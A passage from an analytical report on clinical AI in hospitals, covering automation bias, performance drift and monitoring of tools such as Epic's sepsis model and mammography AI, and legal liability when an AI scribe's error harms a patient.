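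A fall of six percentage points would matter to patients if AI caused it, but the study can't establish that it did. The comparison over time wasn't randomised, so the patients may have differed. The endoscopists also did far more colonoscopies in the second period, 1,382 including those with AI, and may have been more tired or hurried. Even with AI, they found adenomas in only about 25% of patients, which is below the original rate and suggests that something else had changed too. Three months also seems a short time for experts to lose a skill. They may instead have become less attentive without the highlighting they were used to, which might be easier to reverse.

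The study is a good reason to regularly measure how well clinicians perform without the software. A hospital could switch it off for a random sample of patients, although if the software does find more disease, their disease would be more likely to be missed.

### Freedom to overrule

Clinicians don't always defer to software. *Learning from Disagreement* (Singh, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) cites a review which found that they override between 46% and 96% of medication alerts. Many of these alerts are irrelevant, and clinicians who see them all day learn to dismiss them. The same doctor might therefore dismiss a correct drug warning and sign an incorrect note, because each is the quickest thing to do.

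Singh and colleagues, who work for a company that uses clinical AI, describe a hypothetical clinician who accepts 95% of a tool's recommendations. She appears to agree with the tool, but her record is almost no evidence that the recommendations were good, because she would have accepted most of them anyway. For the same reason, a hospital is mistaken to cite a high acceptance rate as evidence of accuracy.

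Sometimes clinicians have no power to overrule an algorithm, as was the case for Arkansas nurses after the state adopted one for home care. Most restrictions are subtler. If accepting a recommendation takes one click and rejecting it takes a written explanation, a doctor who is running late has a reason to accept it, even though she may get the blame if it is wrong. Gitau recommends making it easy for clinicians to disagree.

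### Testing the remedies

The simplest remedy is to make clinicians confirm that they have checked the output, as Ontario's auditor recommended for scribes. This stops a draft from entering the record unopened and identifies who approved it. But the confirmation only records a click, and it doesn't give the doctor more time or show her what the scribe left out. None of the experiments described above tested whether it helps doctors catch a larger share of errors.

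Another idea is to show the AI's answer only after clinicians have given their own. *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 70 American doctors on written cases. Doctors who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85%, while those who answered first scored 75% before seeing it and 82% after. The difference between 85% and 82% could be due to chance, although doctors who saw the AI's opinion first did significantly better on the final diagnosis and next steps. Answering first took about a minute longer per case, or a minute and a half excluding doctors who hadn't followed the instructions.

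Everett and colleagues didn't plant errors in the AI's advice, so their trial can't show whether answering before seeing the AI's advice protects doctors when that advice is wrong. Chanda's doctors all answered first, and they still gave up 17 of the 48 right answers that the AI contradicted. The AI in Everett's trial was supposed to analyse each case independently, but the transcripts suggested that the doctor's answer was influencing its analysis, which could make a doctor's mistake look independently confirmed.

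Having reviewers form their own judgment before they see the AI's output suits some tools better than others. A radiologist can look at a scan before the software's marks appear and lose little time. A clinician using an AI scribe would have to write the note first, which would take the time the scribe is meant to save.

Software can also hide the predictions most likely to be wrong. Jabbour and colleagues tested this in their 2025 experiment by showing some clinicians the message "the model defers to you" instead of a prediction.

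| | No AI | Wrong prediction shown | Wrong prediction hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Hiding the wrong predictions brought unneeded treatment back to about its normal level, but clinicians still missed 11 more of every 100 needed treatments than they had without AI. They may have taken the lack of a prediction about a condition as a sign that the patient didn't have it, even though they had all ticked a box saying they understood that it was not.

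This was also close to a best case, because the researchers used the known diagnoses to decide what to hide. Real software would have to estimate which of its predictions were wrong. Clinicians who had used decision-support tools before missed 2 more needed treatments per 100, while those who hadn't missed 13 more, so practice may help. But the experienced clinicians were also more likely to be older and to be doctors, and the researchers didn't design the study to compare the two groups.

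A hospital could instead measure its own catch rate by planting errors in some drafts and correcting any that clinicians miss before the note enters the record. Airports similarly insert images of weapons into luggage scans. If the true catch rate is about 75%, roughly 70 planted errors would be enough to estimate it to within ten percentage points. A clinic that produced 1,000 notes a week could reach that number in a month by planting an error in one of every 50 notes.

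The main risk of planting errors to test doctors' vigilance is that one stays in a patient's record. Experiments such as Biro's show that planted errors can measure vigilance, but no trial seems to have shown that planting them in routine work improves it. The results would also overstate doctors' vigilance if the planted errors were more obvious than real ones.

Goddard and colleagues linked automation bias to heavy workloads and shortage of time, which gives some indirect support for limits on workload. Nobody appears to have tested a specific limit for doctors who review AI output, but a hospital could work one out from the time a careful review takes. At 4.5 minutes a note, a doctor can check 13 notes an hour, compared with 60 in a business case based on one minute a note.

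## Performance that falls without anyone noticing

The number of notes a doctor can safely check in an hour depends on how often the tool is wrong, and that error rate can change after launch. Drift is a change in patients, practice, equipment or software that makes a tool's past performance a poor guide to its current performance. Silent degradation is a fall in performance that routine measures don't show. Tools bought to save time are especially prone to it because a hospital can keep recording minutes saved while the tool makes more errors.

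### Changes in patients, practice and equipment

The patients may change. *Developing medical imaging AI for emerging infectious diseases* gives the example of a model trained to predict deaths from COVID-19 before there was a vaccine. Once most people were vaccinated, the model would dangerously overestimate their risk. According to *Automated Interpretation of Lung Sounds by Deep Learning in Children With Asthma*, hospital staff had to switch off a widely used alert for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, during the pandemic because the software could not adapt to the new mix of patients.

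A change in clinical practice or coding can also worsen a model's performance, even if the patients stay the same. If a model treats each recorded diagnosis as a sign of risk and the hospital starts recording diagnoses more thoroughly, patients will get higher risk scores even though they are no sicker. People interviewed for *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare* often described models failing in this general way, and the study lists new treatment guidelines and new laboratory hardware among the causes.

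Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, measured some of these effects in the records of 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals. Their model predicted whether a patient would die in hospital within two weeks. It is hard to guess in advance which changes will matter to such a model. At one hospital, doctors began ordering fewer BNP tests, which help to diagnose heart failure. The model's AUC then fell by 0.26 for patients with diseases of the nervous system, a group few people would think to check after a change in heart tests. But when two other hospitals switched to a more sensitive test for heart damage, the researchers found no shift in the data.

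A software upgrade to mammography machines caused a much bigger problem in breast screening. De Vries, Colosimo and colleagues (2023), in *Impact of Different Mammography Systems on Artificial Intelligence Performance*, found that the upgrade roughly tripled the share of women an AI tool flagged for recall. Resetting the tool's threshold lowered its recall rate from 47.7% to 13.0%, according to the paper's accepted manuscript. With thresholds matched to each version of the machines' software, the tool would have flagged 91.4% of the cancers found at screening. It could still tell suspicious images from normal ones, so the upgrade had mainly shifted its scores out of line with the actual risk, which is a failure of calibration.

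Radiologists would probably notice if a tool suddenly flagged nearly half of all women for recall. If the upgrade had lowered the scores instead, the tool would have flagged fewer women and missed more cancers, and the department would have recorded a lighter workload.

The same screening service, NHS Grampian in Scotland, later ran an AI tool alongside its radiologists and paused all changes to its mammography machines during that time, but a different problem arose. De Vries, Lip and colleagues (2026) report in *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* that an old coding error ended staff members' computer sessions after 30 minutes of inactivity. As a result, the images of 4,992 women (29.1%) never reached the AI. The women were not harmed, because two radiologists read every mammogram anyway. In a service that relied on AI as its second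 reader, the fault could have been serious, and the tool's accuracy figures would not have revealed it, since they cover only the images it received.

### Updates from the vendor

The vendor can also change the model, which may help. In *Performance across different versions*, the newer version of Transpara gave its top score to more of the cancers that radiologists had found. But a hospital that sends every top-scoring mammogram to a second radiologist would also need to know how many healthy women now get the top score.

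One way to check an update is to run the old and new versions on the same set of images. *Monitoring AI Software Updates in Mammography* describes a study that did this with a quality assurance scheme that also tests human readers of NHS mammograms. Since the images are the same, any difference in the results must come from the update. But using a fixed set of images also means the test can't reveal a problem specific to one hospital's machines or patients.

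### A prediction that makes itself true

When a hospital acts on a prediction, it changes what happens to the patient, and so changes the data it later uses to judge the prediction. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical cancer centre that wants to give dying patients less radiotherapy because of its side effects. The centre builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour is growing, and reserves treatment for those likely to live longest. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so they no longer get radiotherapy, even though their tumours respond to it better.

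Suppose there are 100 patients with slow-growing tumours and 100 with fast-growing tumours, and radiotherapy helps only those with fast-growing tumours. The model predicts that patients with slow-growing tumours will survive six months and the others will not.

| | Everyone treated | Only slow-growing tumours treated |
|---|---|---|
| Slow-growing tumour, alive at six months (of 100) | 60 | 60 |
| Fast-growing tumour, alive at six months (of 100) | 40 | 20 |
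| Correct predictions (of 200) | 120 | 140 |
| AUC | 0.60 | 0.71 |

Twenty more patients die because the treatment is withheld, which makes the model's pessimistic predictions come true and raises its accuracy from 60% to 70%. A hospital that monitored only accuracy would conclude that the model had improved.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that this doesn't depend on unusual numbers in a simple setting where the hospital used to treat everybody or nobody, the model splits patients into two groups, and the mix of patients stays the same. If the treatment helps both groups and the hospital now reserves it for the group with the better outlook, the model's AUC cannot fall. If the hospital used to treat everybody, the group that loses the treatment is worse off. Real hospitals are more complicated, but a system short of money or beds may well ration treatment by prognosis.

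The error can also become permanent. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a hypothetical hospital that refuses ECMO to patients whose predicted chance of survival is less than 10%. ECMO is a scarce treatment in which a machine oxygenates the blood outside the body. If ECMO improves, some of the refused patients might survive with it, but the hospital's records won't show this because none of them receive it.

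### A good tool that appears to fail

Many hospital tools are meant to prompt treatment, and when that treatment works, it makes them look less accurate than they are. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 patients will deteriorate unless somebody intervenes. A tool flags 90 of them, along with 200 who would have been fine. Staff act on the alerts and prevent 60 of the deteriorations. The tool had flagged 30 of the 40 patients who still deteriorate. Its sensitivity therefore appears to be 75% instead of 90%, and 10% of its alerts appear to have been correct instead of 31%.

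*Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (Ansari, Baur and Admon, 2026) simulated the monitoring of tools whose real performance never changed. When alerts raised the share of patients treated by 16 percentage points, measured sensitivity was about 40% too low and the measured share of correct alerts was about 65% too low. A hospital might therefore retrain or abandon a tool whose measured performance fell because its alerts led to treatment that saved lives.

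They propose a correction, which for sensitivity amounts to

sensitivity = 1 − missed cases / (observed cases + prevented cases)

In the example, this gives 1 − 10/(40 + 60), or 90%. Nobody can count the prevented cases directly, so the hospital has to estimate them from how many more patients got the treatment and how well it works. The estimate will be wrong if doctors chose whom to treat for reasons missing from the records. The method worked in simulations, but only for tools that make a single yes-or-no prediction per patient.

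Stable calibration isn't reassuring either. If 20% of patients with a predicted risk of 20% have a heart attack both before and after launch, acting on the predictions has prevented no heart attacks in that group. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that, in their simple setting, a model that is well calibrated both before and after launch has not changed patients' outcomes.

A hospital has to know what treatment its patients got and what happened to them, as well as whether the predictions were right. Comparing outcomes before and after launch is a start, although other things will also have changed. Van Amsterdam and colleagues say the best test is to give the tool to some randomly chosen clinicians and not to others, then compare their patients' outcomes.

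### Counting missed cases

Managers can measure a queue the same day, but a missed diagnosis may take months to appear. The Grampian researchers need three years of follow-up before they can calculate the true sensitivity of either their radiologists or the AI.

Delay is only part of the problem, because urgent patients are also rare. Suppose that a triage tool's sensitivity was 90% at launch and has fallen to 80%, so that it now misses twice as many urgent patients. The number of confirmed urgent cases needed to detect the fall is

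*n* = (1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1) + 0.84 × √(0.8 × 0.2))² / (0.9 − 0.8)²

which comes to about 86. The 1.96 keeps the risk of a false alarm at 5% (in a two-sided test), and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the fall. If 2% of requests are urgent, 86 urgent cases require 4,300 requests with known outcomes. If the service follows up only a random 5% of requests, it has to receive 86,000.

| Sensitivity falls from 90% to | Confirmed urgent cases | Requests with known outcomes | Requests if 5% are followed up |
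|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 24 | 1,200 | 24,000 |
| 80% | 86 | 4,300 | 86,000 |
| 85% | 316 | 15,800 | 316,000 |

A service with 500 requests a week would need more than three years to receive 86,000, and during that time it would miss one more urgent patient every week than it did at launch.

These figures are optimistic because they assume that the original 90% is exactly right. If the service has to estimate sensitivity both before and after, it needs about 199 urgent cases in each period. The 5% must also include patients whom the tool did not flag, or verification bias will hide the missed cases. Twenty services that pooled their results could have an answer in about nine weeks, but the average might hide a fault at one of them.

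Meanwhile, the efficiency figures may improve. If drift lowered the tool's scores, it would have much the same effect as the lean setting in the earlier triage example, and the dashboard would show shorter queues and more patients handled per clinician.

### The Epic sepsis model

A sepsis alert from Epic, an American company that sells electronic health records, is the best-known case of a hospital tool that performed worse than its users believed. Epic released it in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. In 2021, University of Michigan researchers published an evaluation of the tool using 38,455 hospital stays, 2,552 of which involved sepsis. The tool produced alerts in 18% of all stays but missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases, or 67%, according to NHLBI, the US government's heart, lung and blood institute. By these figures, only about one in eight stays with an alert involved sepsis.

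Epic's sepsis model may never have worked well on the patients doctors cared about, so drift may not have caused its poor performance. University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* quotes one of the researchers as saying that Epic's own analysis wasn't wrong but had defined sepsis by billing codes. Results also varied widely between hospitals, with AUCs in outside tests ranging from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*.

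In 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model, which hospitals can train on their own patients' records. Wong, Currey and colleagues tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four American health systems (*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, 2026). It did better than the first version at all four, with AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92 compared with 0.65 to 0.84. To compare the sites, the researchers set each site's threshold so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

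| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score needed to catch 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Share of patients with an alert who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases left out of the test | 30.1% | 15.4% | 9.8% | 20.0% |

The second row shows the risk of copying another hospital's settings. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, the model would have caught far fewer than 60% of its cases, even with the software working properly. The last row covers patients who developed sepsis in their first hour, before the blood count results that the model needs were available. If the model caught 60% of the remaining cases at Michigan, it caught only about 42% of all sepsis cases there, although staff may have recognised many of the early ones without it.

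Feedback may also have made these results look better than they were. The study counted a patient as having sepsis only if doctors had ordered cultures and antibiotics, and an alert can prompt a doctor to order both. An alert could therefore help create the evidence that it was correct, and a patient with sepsis whom nobody treated would not count as a miss. Wong and colleagues checked for this and found that sepsis rates had not changed after the new version arrived, which is fairly reassuring. They did not study whether the new version saved lives.

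A model can also become outdated because a hospital does not replace it. According to Epic, more than 100 organisations were still using the first version in August 2025.

### How many hospitals check

American hospitals say they check their predictive AI a good deal. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) reports survey results showing that 71% of hospitals used predictive AI in 2024. Those hospitals answered as follows.

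| Check | Done for all or most models | Done for some or few | Don't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 71% | 11% | 15% |
| Bias | 57% | 17% | 21% |
| Performance after launch | 58% | 20% | 18% |

The "don't know" answers are the most worrying. The survey went to the person who knew most about the hospital's information technology, typically its chief information officer, yet nearly one in five could not say whether anyone was monitoring the tools after launch. Only about half of hospitals responded, and those that neglect monitoring may have been less likely to respond. The percentages also don't measure how good the checks were.

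The University of Minnesota reports lower figures from the 2023 round of the same survey, with 61% of hospitals evaluating their models for accuracy and 44% for bias. These figures seem to count only hospitals that checked all or most of their models. On that basis, the share of hospitals checking for bias rose from 44% to 57% in a year.

Small, rural and independent hospitals were less likely to check their AI's performance. Use of AI grew fastest in administrative work, where the share of AI-using hospitals that applied it to billing rose from 36% to 61% and to scheduling from 51% to 67%. Vendors may not monitor performance either, since only about 9% of the health AI models approved by the FDA came with a plan for surveillance after launch, according to research cited in *Development and Validation of Echocardiography Artificial Intelligence Models*.

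An official commission in the UK has recommended continuous monitoring. Jennifer Dixon of the Health Foundation said the real test would be whether the NHS has "the capacity, skills and systems" to do it, the MHRA reports. Haris Shuaib, whose company monitors AI in the NHS, said performance can change once systems are in routine use. He has a commercial interest in saying so, but the Grampian results support his claim.

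### What each kind of monitoring misses

**Calibration checks** compare predicted risks with what happened. If a model gives each of 500 patients a 10% risk, about 50 of them should have the event, and 80 events would suggest that the model now underestimates risk. This check would catch the COVID-19 model's overestimates. But a tool that gave every patient the average risk would be perfectly calibrated and would not pick out anyone who needed help. Calibration checks are also slow because they have to wait for outcomes.

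**Control charts** plot a figure such as the share of requests flagged each month, with limits that chance alone should rarely cross. If a tool normally flags 20% of 1,000 monthly requests, the usual limits would be about 16% and 24%. A lasting drop to 18% would stay within those limits. A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart adds up the monthly differences from the normal rate, so six months at 18% would show as a shortfall of 12 percentage points. Either chart can show a change within weeks, without waiting for any diagnosis.

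But the flagging rate can stay the same while the tool gets worse. A tool that flagged 18 urgent patients and 182 others in one month might later flag 12 urgent patients and 188 others, and the total would be 200 in both months. Charts of predictive performance also have the feedback problem. Ansari and colleagues point out that one CUSUM method for detecting changes in calibration becomes less effective as clinicians trust the model more.

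**Input-shift alarms** look for changes in the data without waiting for outcomes, which makes them much faster than counting deaths or missed diagnoses. Subasri and colleagues' alarm took two weeks of patients at a time, compared the pattern of the model's predictions with the pattern in earlier data, and went off if the difference was too large to be chance. It found no shift for the pandemic as a whole but found one in April 2020, during the first wave. An alarm can't show whether patients are worse off, though, and it can miss a change in the link between data and disease. If a new treatment halves the death rate among patients whose records look the same as before, the inputs and predictions won't change, but the predictions will be wrong.

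**Audits of unflagged patients** come closest to measuring how many urgent cases the tool misses. A clinician reviews a random sample of patients the tool did not flag, or staff link these patients' records to later admissions and deaths. This requires a great many patients, as the table of sample sizes shows. An auditor can save effort by sampling mostly patients who scored just below the threshold, but will then see few of those the tool wrongly scored far below it. If a patient never mentioned the key symptom, the auditor may miss the urgent problem just as the tool did.

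A hospital can avoid the feedback problem by hiding the tool's output for some patients, chosen at random, and checking how well it would have done. Ansari and colleagues warn that this becomes hard to justify once the tool is part of normal care. The Grampian study used a less drastic method, in which radiologists made their decision first and saw the AI's opinion only if it recommended recalling a woman they had cleared. This kept their routine reading free of the AI's influence and led to the diagnosis of 11 more cancers among 10,889 women, but it also increased the radiologists' work by 6%.

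### Tools that hold up or improve

Some tools keep working despite drift. Grampian's AI still found extra cancers with thresholds based on older images from the same site. The vendor had recommended recalibrating it, but the service had not had time. The AI flagged 14.6% of women for recall, compared with 13.0% in the earlier study, a far smaller change than the tripling after the machine upgrade. In Toronto, models trained at teaching hospitals transferred well to community hospitals, although the reverse was not true.

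Retraining can repair some of the damage. Subasri and colleagues simulated the period from March 2019 to August 2020 and found that retraining the model when the alarm detected a shift worked better than retraining at fixed intervals, and much better than leaving the model unchanged. They report that it raised AUC by 0.44 compared with the unchanged model during the pandemic. Since AUC cannot exceed 1, the unchanged model could have scored at most 0.56, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing, so the exact figure needs confirming elsewhere.

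Retraining has its own risks. The Toronto model could lose what it had learned if it trained for too long on recent patients, and adding more data from community hospitals made it perform worse in teaching hospitals. A model retrained on patients it helped to treat can also learn from its own effects. In the radiotherapy example, the new records would show that only 20% of patients with fast-growing tumours survive six months, and the updated model would recommend even more strongly against treating them.

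## Responsibility when a tool causes harm

If nobody notices that a tool has got worse, the first sign may be an injured patient. By then several organisations will have made decisions that contributed to the injury, but a claim for compensation usually starts with whoever treated the patient.

Suppose a hospital doctor tells a man with severe itching to take hydroxyzine, an antihistamine. The AI scribe writes "hydralazine", a drug that lowers blood pressure. The doctor is running 40 minutes late and signs the note after a glance. A colleague who was not in the room prescribes hydralazine from the note, and the patient faints, breaking his hip.

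| | What it controlled | What it knew or could have found out | Could the patient make it pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor | The model, its updates and its instructions | How often the scribe gets drugs wrong | Possibly, but the claim would be hard and expensive |
| Purchasing body | Which products hospitals could easily buy | The results of its own tests | Probably not |
| Ministry | Money, targets and deadlines | How strong the evidence was | Probably not |
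| Hospital | The choice of scribe, training, monitoring and the length of clinics | Errors in its own notes, if it sampled them | Yes |
| Doctor | Whether she read and corrected the note | What she had told the patient | Yes, though her employer would normally pay |

Vendors are best placed to know the error rate. An executive at Accurx, a British vendor, told Healthcare Management's *'L-plate' style staged authorisations recommended for AI healthcare* that the company reviews a random sample of its AI scribe's notes every month. A purchasing body may also know a good deal, as Supply Ontario did when its evaluators noted that tools had recorded the wrong drugs.

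Yet neither the purchasing body nor the ministry is likely to face the patient in court. Lawton, Morgan and colleagues (2024), in *Clinicians risk becoming 'liability sinks' for artificial intelligence*, consider even a claim against a regulator a stretch, because the patient would have to prove that it owed him a duty of care. The purchasing body and the ministry could presumably raise the same objection. Both answer to auditors and legislators, who can criticise a programme but don't compensate patients for their injuries.

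If hospital managers fill the minutes the scribe saves with another patient, the doctor has less time to check each note. She can't change the clinic schedule by herself, but a claim about whether she read one note properly may never address the schedule. The patient could instead sue the hospital for failings in how it ran the system, such as poor training. He would need much more evidence for that than a signature on a note.

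### What the patient would have to prove

*Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, by Lavy, Munden and colleagues, sets out how English law would probably treat accidental harm of this kind. They wrote it for the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, which clarifies how English law applies to new technology. Sir Geoffrey Vos, one of England's most senior judges, chairs the taskforce, according to Fountain Court Chambers' *Jacob Turner co-authors UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Legal Statement on AI Harms* (2026).

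The taskforce concluded that existing contract and negligence law can deal with most cases. An AI system is not a legal person, so the patient can't sue the scribe and has to find a person or organisation that is legally responsible for it. The statement doesn't bind judges, though Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) expects it to persuade them.

The patient would most likely sue the NHS trust that employs the doctor. If he claims that she was negligent, he has to show that her care fell below the standard of a reasonable doctor and that this probably caused his injury.

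Breach of duty should be fairly easy to prove. Under the *Bolam* test, as refined in *Bolitho*, a doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion would support what she did and that opinion withstands logical analysis. Few doctors would defend signing a note after a glance. Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) adds that professionals who don't understand their AI tool, or don't properly oversee its output, risk a finding of negligence.

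Causation could be harder to prove, because the patient has to show what would probably have happened with proper care. If careful readers catch 90% of such errors, reading the note would probably have saved him. If they catch only about a third, as in the simulation by Biro and colleagues, the trust could argue that the doctor would probably have missed the error anyway. A court would look at this particular error, though, and a doctor may well notice a wrong drug more easily than most errors. Still, the trust's argument implies that the less effective human review is, the harder it may be to hold anybody liable for skipping it.

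There may be a way around this when several people were at fault. English courts sometimes accept that a breach of duty "materially contributed" to a single harm, even if it was neither necessary nor sufficient to cause it. The taskforce saw no reason in principle why that couldn't apply to AI.

The patient may not need to prove that the doctor was at fault. Hospitals have a "non-delegable" duty to treat patients safely, which they still owe when they give the work to someone else. Mishcon de Reya reads the statement to mean that a hospital is likely to be liable when AI causes harm that it had a duty to prevent, even if it was not negligent in using the AI. Clyde & Co agrees that a trust probably can't escape liability by blaming a defective tool, but expects defendants to argue that a claim fails if a clinician reasonably relied on output that turned out to be wrong.

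Those two readings are hard to reconcile, and the courts have not yet settled the question. It matters much less for the scribe, whose note the doctor could have checked against what she remembered saying, than for a risk score or a summary of a long record that no clinician could reasonably have known was wrong.

### Crumple zones and liability sinks

Lawton and colleagues argue that the clinician may become a "liability sink", absorbing liability for an AI system that she didn't design and can't fully understand. They build on *Moral crumple zones*, a 2019 paper by M.C. Elish, on how the nearest human operator may take most of the blame when a partly automated system fails. Elish compares this operator, who shields the technology and its makers from blame, to the part of a car that crumples to protect the people inside.

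Tesla's Autopilot is an example from outside medicine. In many collisions, it stopped controlling the car less than a second before the first impact. A driver can't do much in that time, but would probably still be liable in a country such as the UK, where liability depends on fault.

Lawton and colleagues also see a commercial reason for the arrangement. Vendors can get a tool to market more cheaply and quickly if it only supports a clinician's decision. A hospital that wants to save time has a similar incentive, because it benefits from the minutes saved while the clinician remains responsible for anything she misses.

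A clinician who refuses to use AI may also face criticism. The taskforce gives the example of a radiologist who does not use a system that finds tumours effectively. Results like those of the Swedish breast screening trial will make such criticism easier to support.

At least in the NHS, the liability sink exposes clinicians to blame more than to financial loss. NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against the health service, says its schemes cover harm from AI, including AI that staff used without approval, but not the defence of criminal charges. It considers a claim far more likely to be brought against the NHS organisation that treated the patient than against a developer. But when a trust pays because its employee was negligent, a court or a settlement has usually treated that employee as the one at fault. Clinicians involved in such incidents can suffer depression, anxiety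 and post-traumatic stress.

Clinicians seem to feel exposed to liability when they use AI. Nouis, Uren and Jariwala interviewed 40 clinicians, administrators and developers at one NHS trust for *Evaluating accountability, transparency, and bias in AI-assisted healthcare decision-making* (2025). The clinicians felt ultimately liable for patients' outcomes, but they relied on AI and wondered who would be liable if it malfunctioned.

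American juries may be more lenient with doctors than Lawton and colleagues fear. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* describes an experiment in which 2,000 US adults judged doctors who had accepted or rejected an AI system's advice. Participants assigned less liability to doctors who accepted the advice, even when it departed from standard care. The experiment covered precision medicine rather than real court cases, and none of its scenarios involved a doctor signing an unread note. If real juries judge the same way, doctors who worry about lawsuits have a reason to accept the AI's advice, which would weaken the human check on it.

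### The case for leaving it with the doctor

There are good reasons to keep the doctor responsible. She heard the conversation and sees the note before it can do harm. If she could blame the scribe for its errors, she would have less reason to read its drafts. A simple rule also helps the patient, who can sue one trust instead of waiting while a vendor, a purchasing agency and a ministry blame each other. Lawton and colleagues themselves say that a claim based on a clinician's negligence is easier to establish and takes less evidence.

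One psychiatrist quoted in *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence* said that a doctor is supposed to oversee the AI, so if the doctor trusts it and the patient dies, "it's still the psychiatrist's fault".

The argument works better for scribes than for most tools. A doctor who receives an unexplained treatment recommendation can only trust or ignore it, but she can correct a draft note as long as the hospital gives her time to read it.

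People who answered the National Commission's call for evidence strongly agreed that AI should not take full responsibility for clinical decisions, according to Patient Safety Learning. Many also wanted manufacturers and health care providers to share the liability. These views are compatible because a doctor can be responsible for reading the note an AI scribe writes, while the vendor is liable if the scribe confuses drugs too often and the hospital is liable if its clinics are too short to allow checking.

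Browne Jacobson's *AI in healthcare* reports that between 77% and 88% of respondents in each group said the current legal framework was insufficient or had significant gaps. Those shares are high even for respondents to an official consultation. This finding doesn't contradict the taskforce, because the law can provide an answer that people still find unfair or can't afford to obtain.

The Commission's final report came out on 10 September 2026 (MHRA, *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare*, 2026). It recommended shared responsibility, with contracts setting out what the manufacturer and the provider must each do to control risks. One aim is to prevent frontline staff from being "left carrying the full weight of post-deployment responsibilities" (HTN, *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*). The Commission recognised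 the danger of liability sinks but made no specific recommendation on product liability law, which disappointed the Medical Protection Society, an organisation that supports doctors facing claims.

### Claims against the vendor

In Great Britain, the Consumer Protection Act 1987 lets people claim for injuries from a defective product without proving that anyone was careless. But the Act predates most software, and programs sold on their own don't fit its definition of a product. A scanner with built-in AI might count, while an AI scribe probably doesn't. An injured patient could still sue the vendor for negligence, but would need expensive technical evidence about a system whose workings are hard to explain.

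The Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, proposes changing the law to treat software and AI as products, however the supplier delivers them. If a defect is exceptionally difficult to prove, a court could presume one unless the producer shows otherwise. The proposals are set out in *Product liability*, a consultation open until 14 January 2027. The final recommendations should follow in late 2027, and Parliament would then have to act on them.

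The European Union has moved faster, with a new Product Liability Directive that expressly covers software and harm from later updates and lets courts presume a defect or a causal link in complex cases, according to the Medical Protection Society's *Closing the AI liability gap* (2026). Member states must adopt it by December 2026. The society expects it to apply in Northern Ireland from 9 December, so patients there may soon have claims that patients in England do not.

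Even under the new rules, a scribe that writes the wrong drug may not be legally defective. The Law Commission says the present test for a defect is whether a product is as safe as people are generally entitled to expect. A vendor whose instructions tell doctors to check every draft could argue that nobody is entitled to expect a perfect one. The patient's lawyers could reply that the vendor sold the scribe to save time, and that it saves much less if doctors have to check every word. A court would have to decide how much checking a vendor can reasonably assume.

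The Medical Protection Society, which has an interest in moving liability away from doctors, gives the example of an AI system that wrongly recommends a higher dose of warfarin, a blood thinner, for a woman who has just had diarrhoea and vomiting. Her GP follows the advice and she has a serious bleed. The society says the developer should share the liability, which seems right. But a GP might also be expected to know that a stomach illness can strengthen warfarin's effect, so the example doesn't support excusing the GP.

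For now, most of the vendor's responsibility depends on its contract with the hospital trust. If the trust compensates the patient, it may be able to recover some of the cost under the contract or by asking a court for a contribution. If the claim costs £600,000 and the contract limits the vendor's liability to £100,000, the trust, or the scheme that covers it, would pay at least £500,000, years after the trust counted the time saved in its business case.

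The Medical Protection Society told an Irish consultation that AI providers sometimes limit or exclude responsibility for how their systems perform, and called this a significant issue in practice, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *Liability 'gap' in AI health guidance* (2026). In the United States, critics have long complained about similar "hold harmless" clauses in contracts for electronic health records.

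NHS Resolution advises trusts to make manufacturers carry enough indemnity cover and to agree a clear way to recover money from them. NHS England gives similar advice in its guidance on scribes, but acknowledges that liability for AI "remains complex and largely uncharted", as Pulse reports. A large national buyer could probably negotiate better terms than a single GP practice, which is a good argument for central purchasing.

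### How errors get reported

Compensating one patient doesn't stop the scribe from confusing the same two drugs again. Suppose it does so once in every 20,000 notes. A hospital that produces 2,000 notes a week would have one such error about every ten weeks, probably with a different doctor each time, and each would look like the doctor's own mistake. Fifty hospitals of that size would have five a week between them. The pattern would be obvious if somebody collected the reports and each report mentioned the scribe.

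The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) runs a public health system for military veterans. The VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026) examined two general chatbots that staff may use with patients' information. At the time, the VA had no way to identify records written with AI. Its incident system receives about 180,000 reports a year, and the inspectors found none that mentioned AI.

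The chatbots very likely caused some problems. Of 135 prompts that staff had shared with one another, 79 were clinical, and 56 of those were for writing clinical notes. The inspectors cite a study in which 1.5% of AI output in clinical documentation was invented, and 44% of the inventions could have affected a patient's diagnosis or treatment if left uncorrected. Staff probably recorded what happened to the patient without mentioning the software, or never knew it was involved. The VA's patient safety lead for AI called the problem "very tricky".

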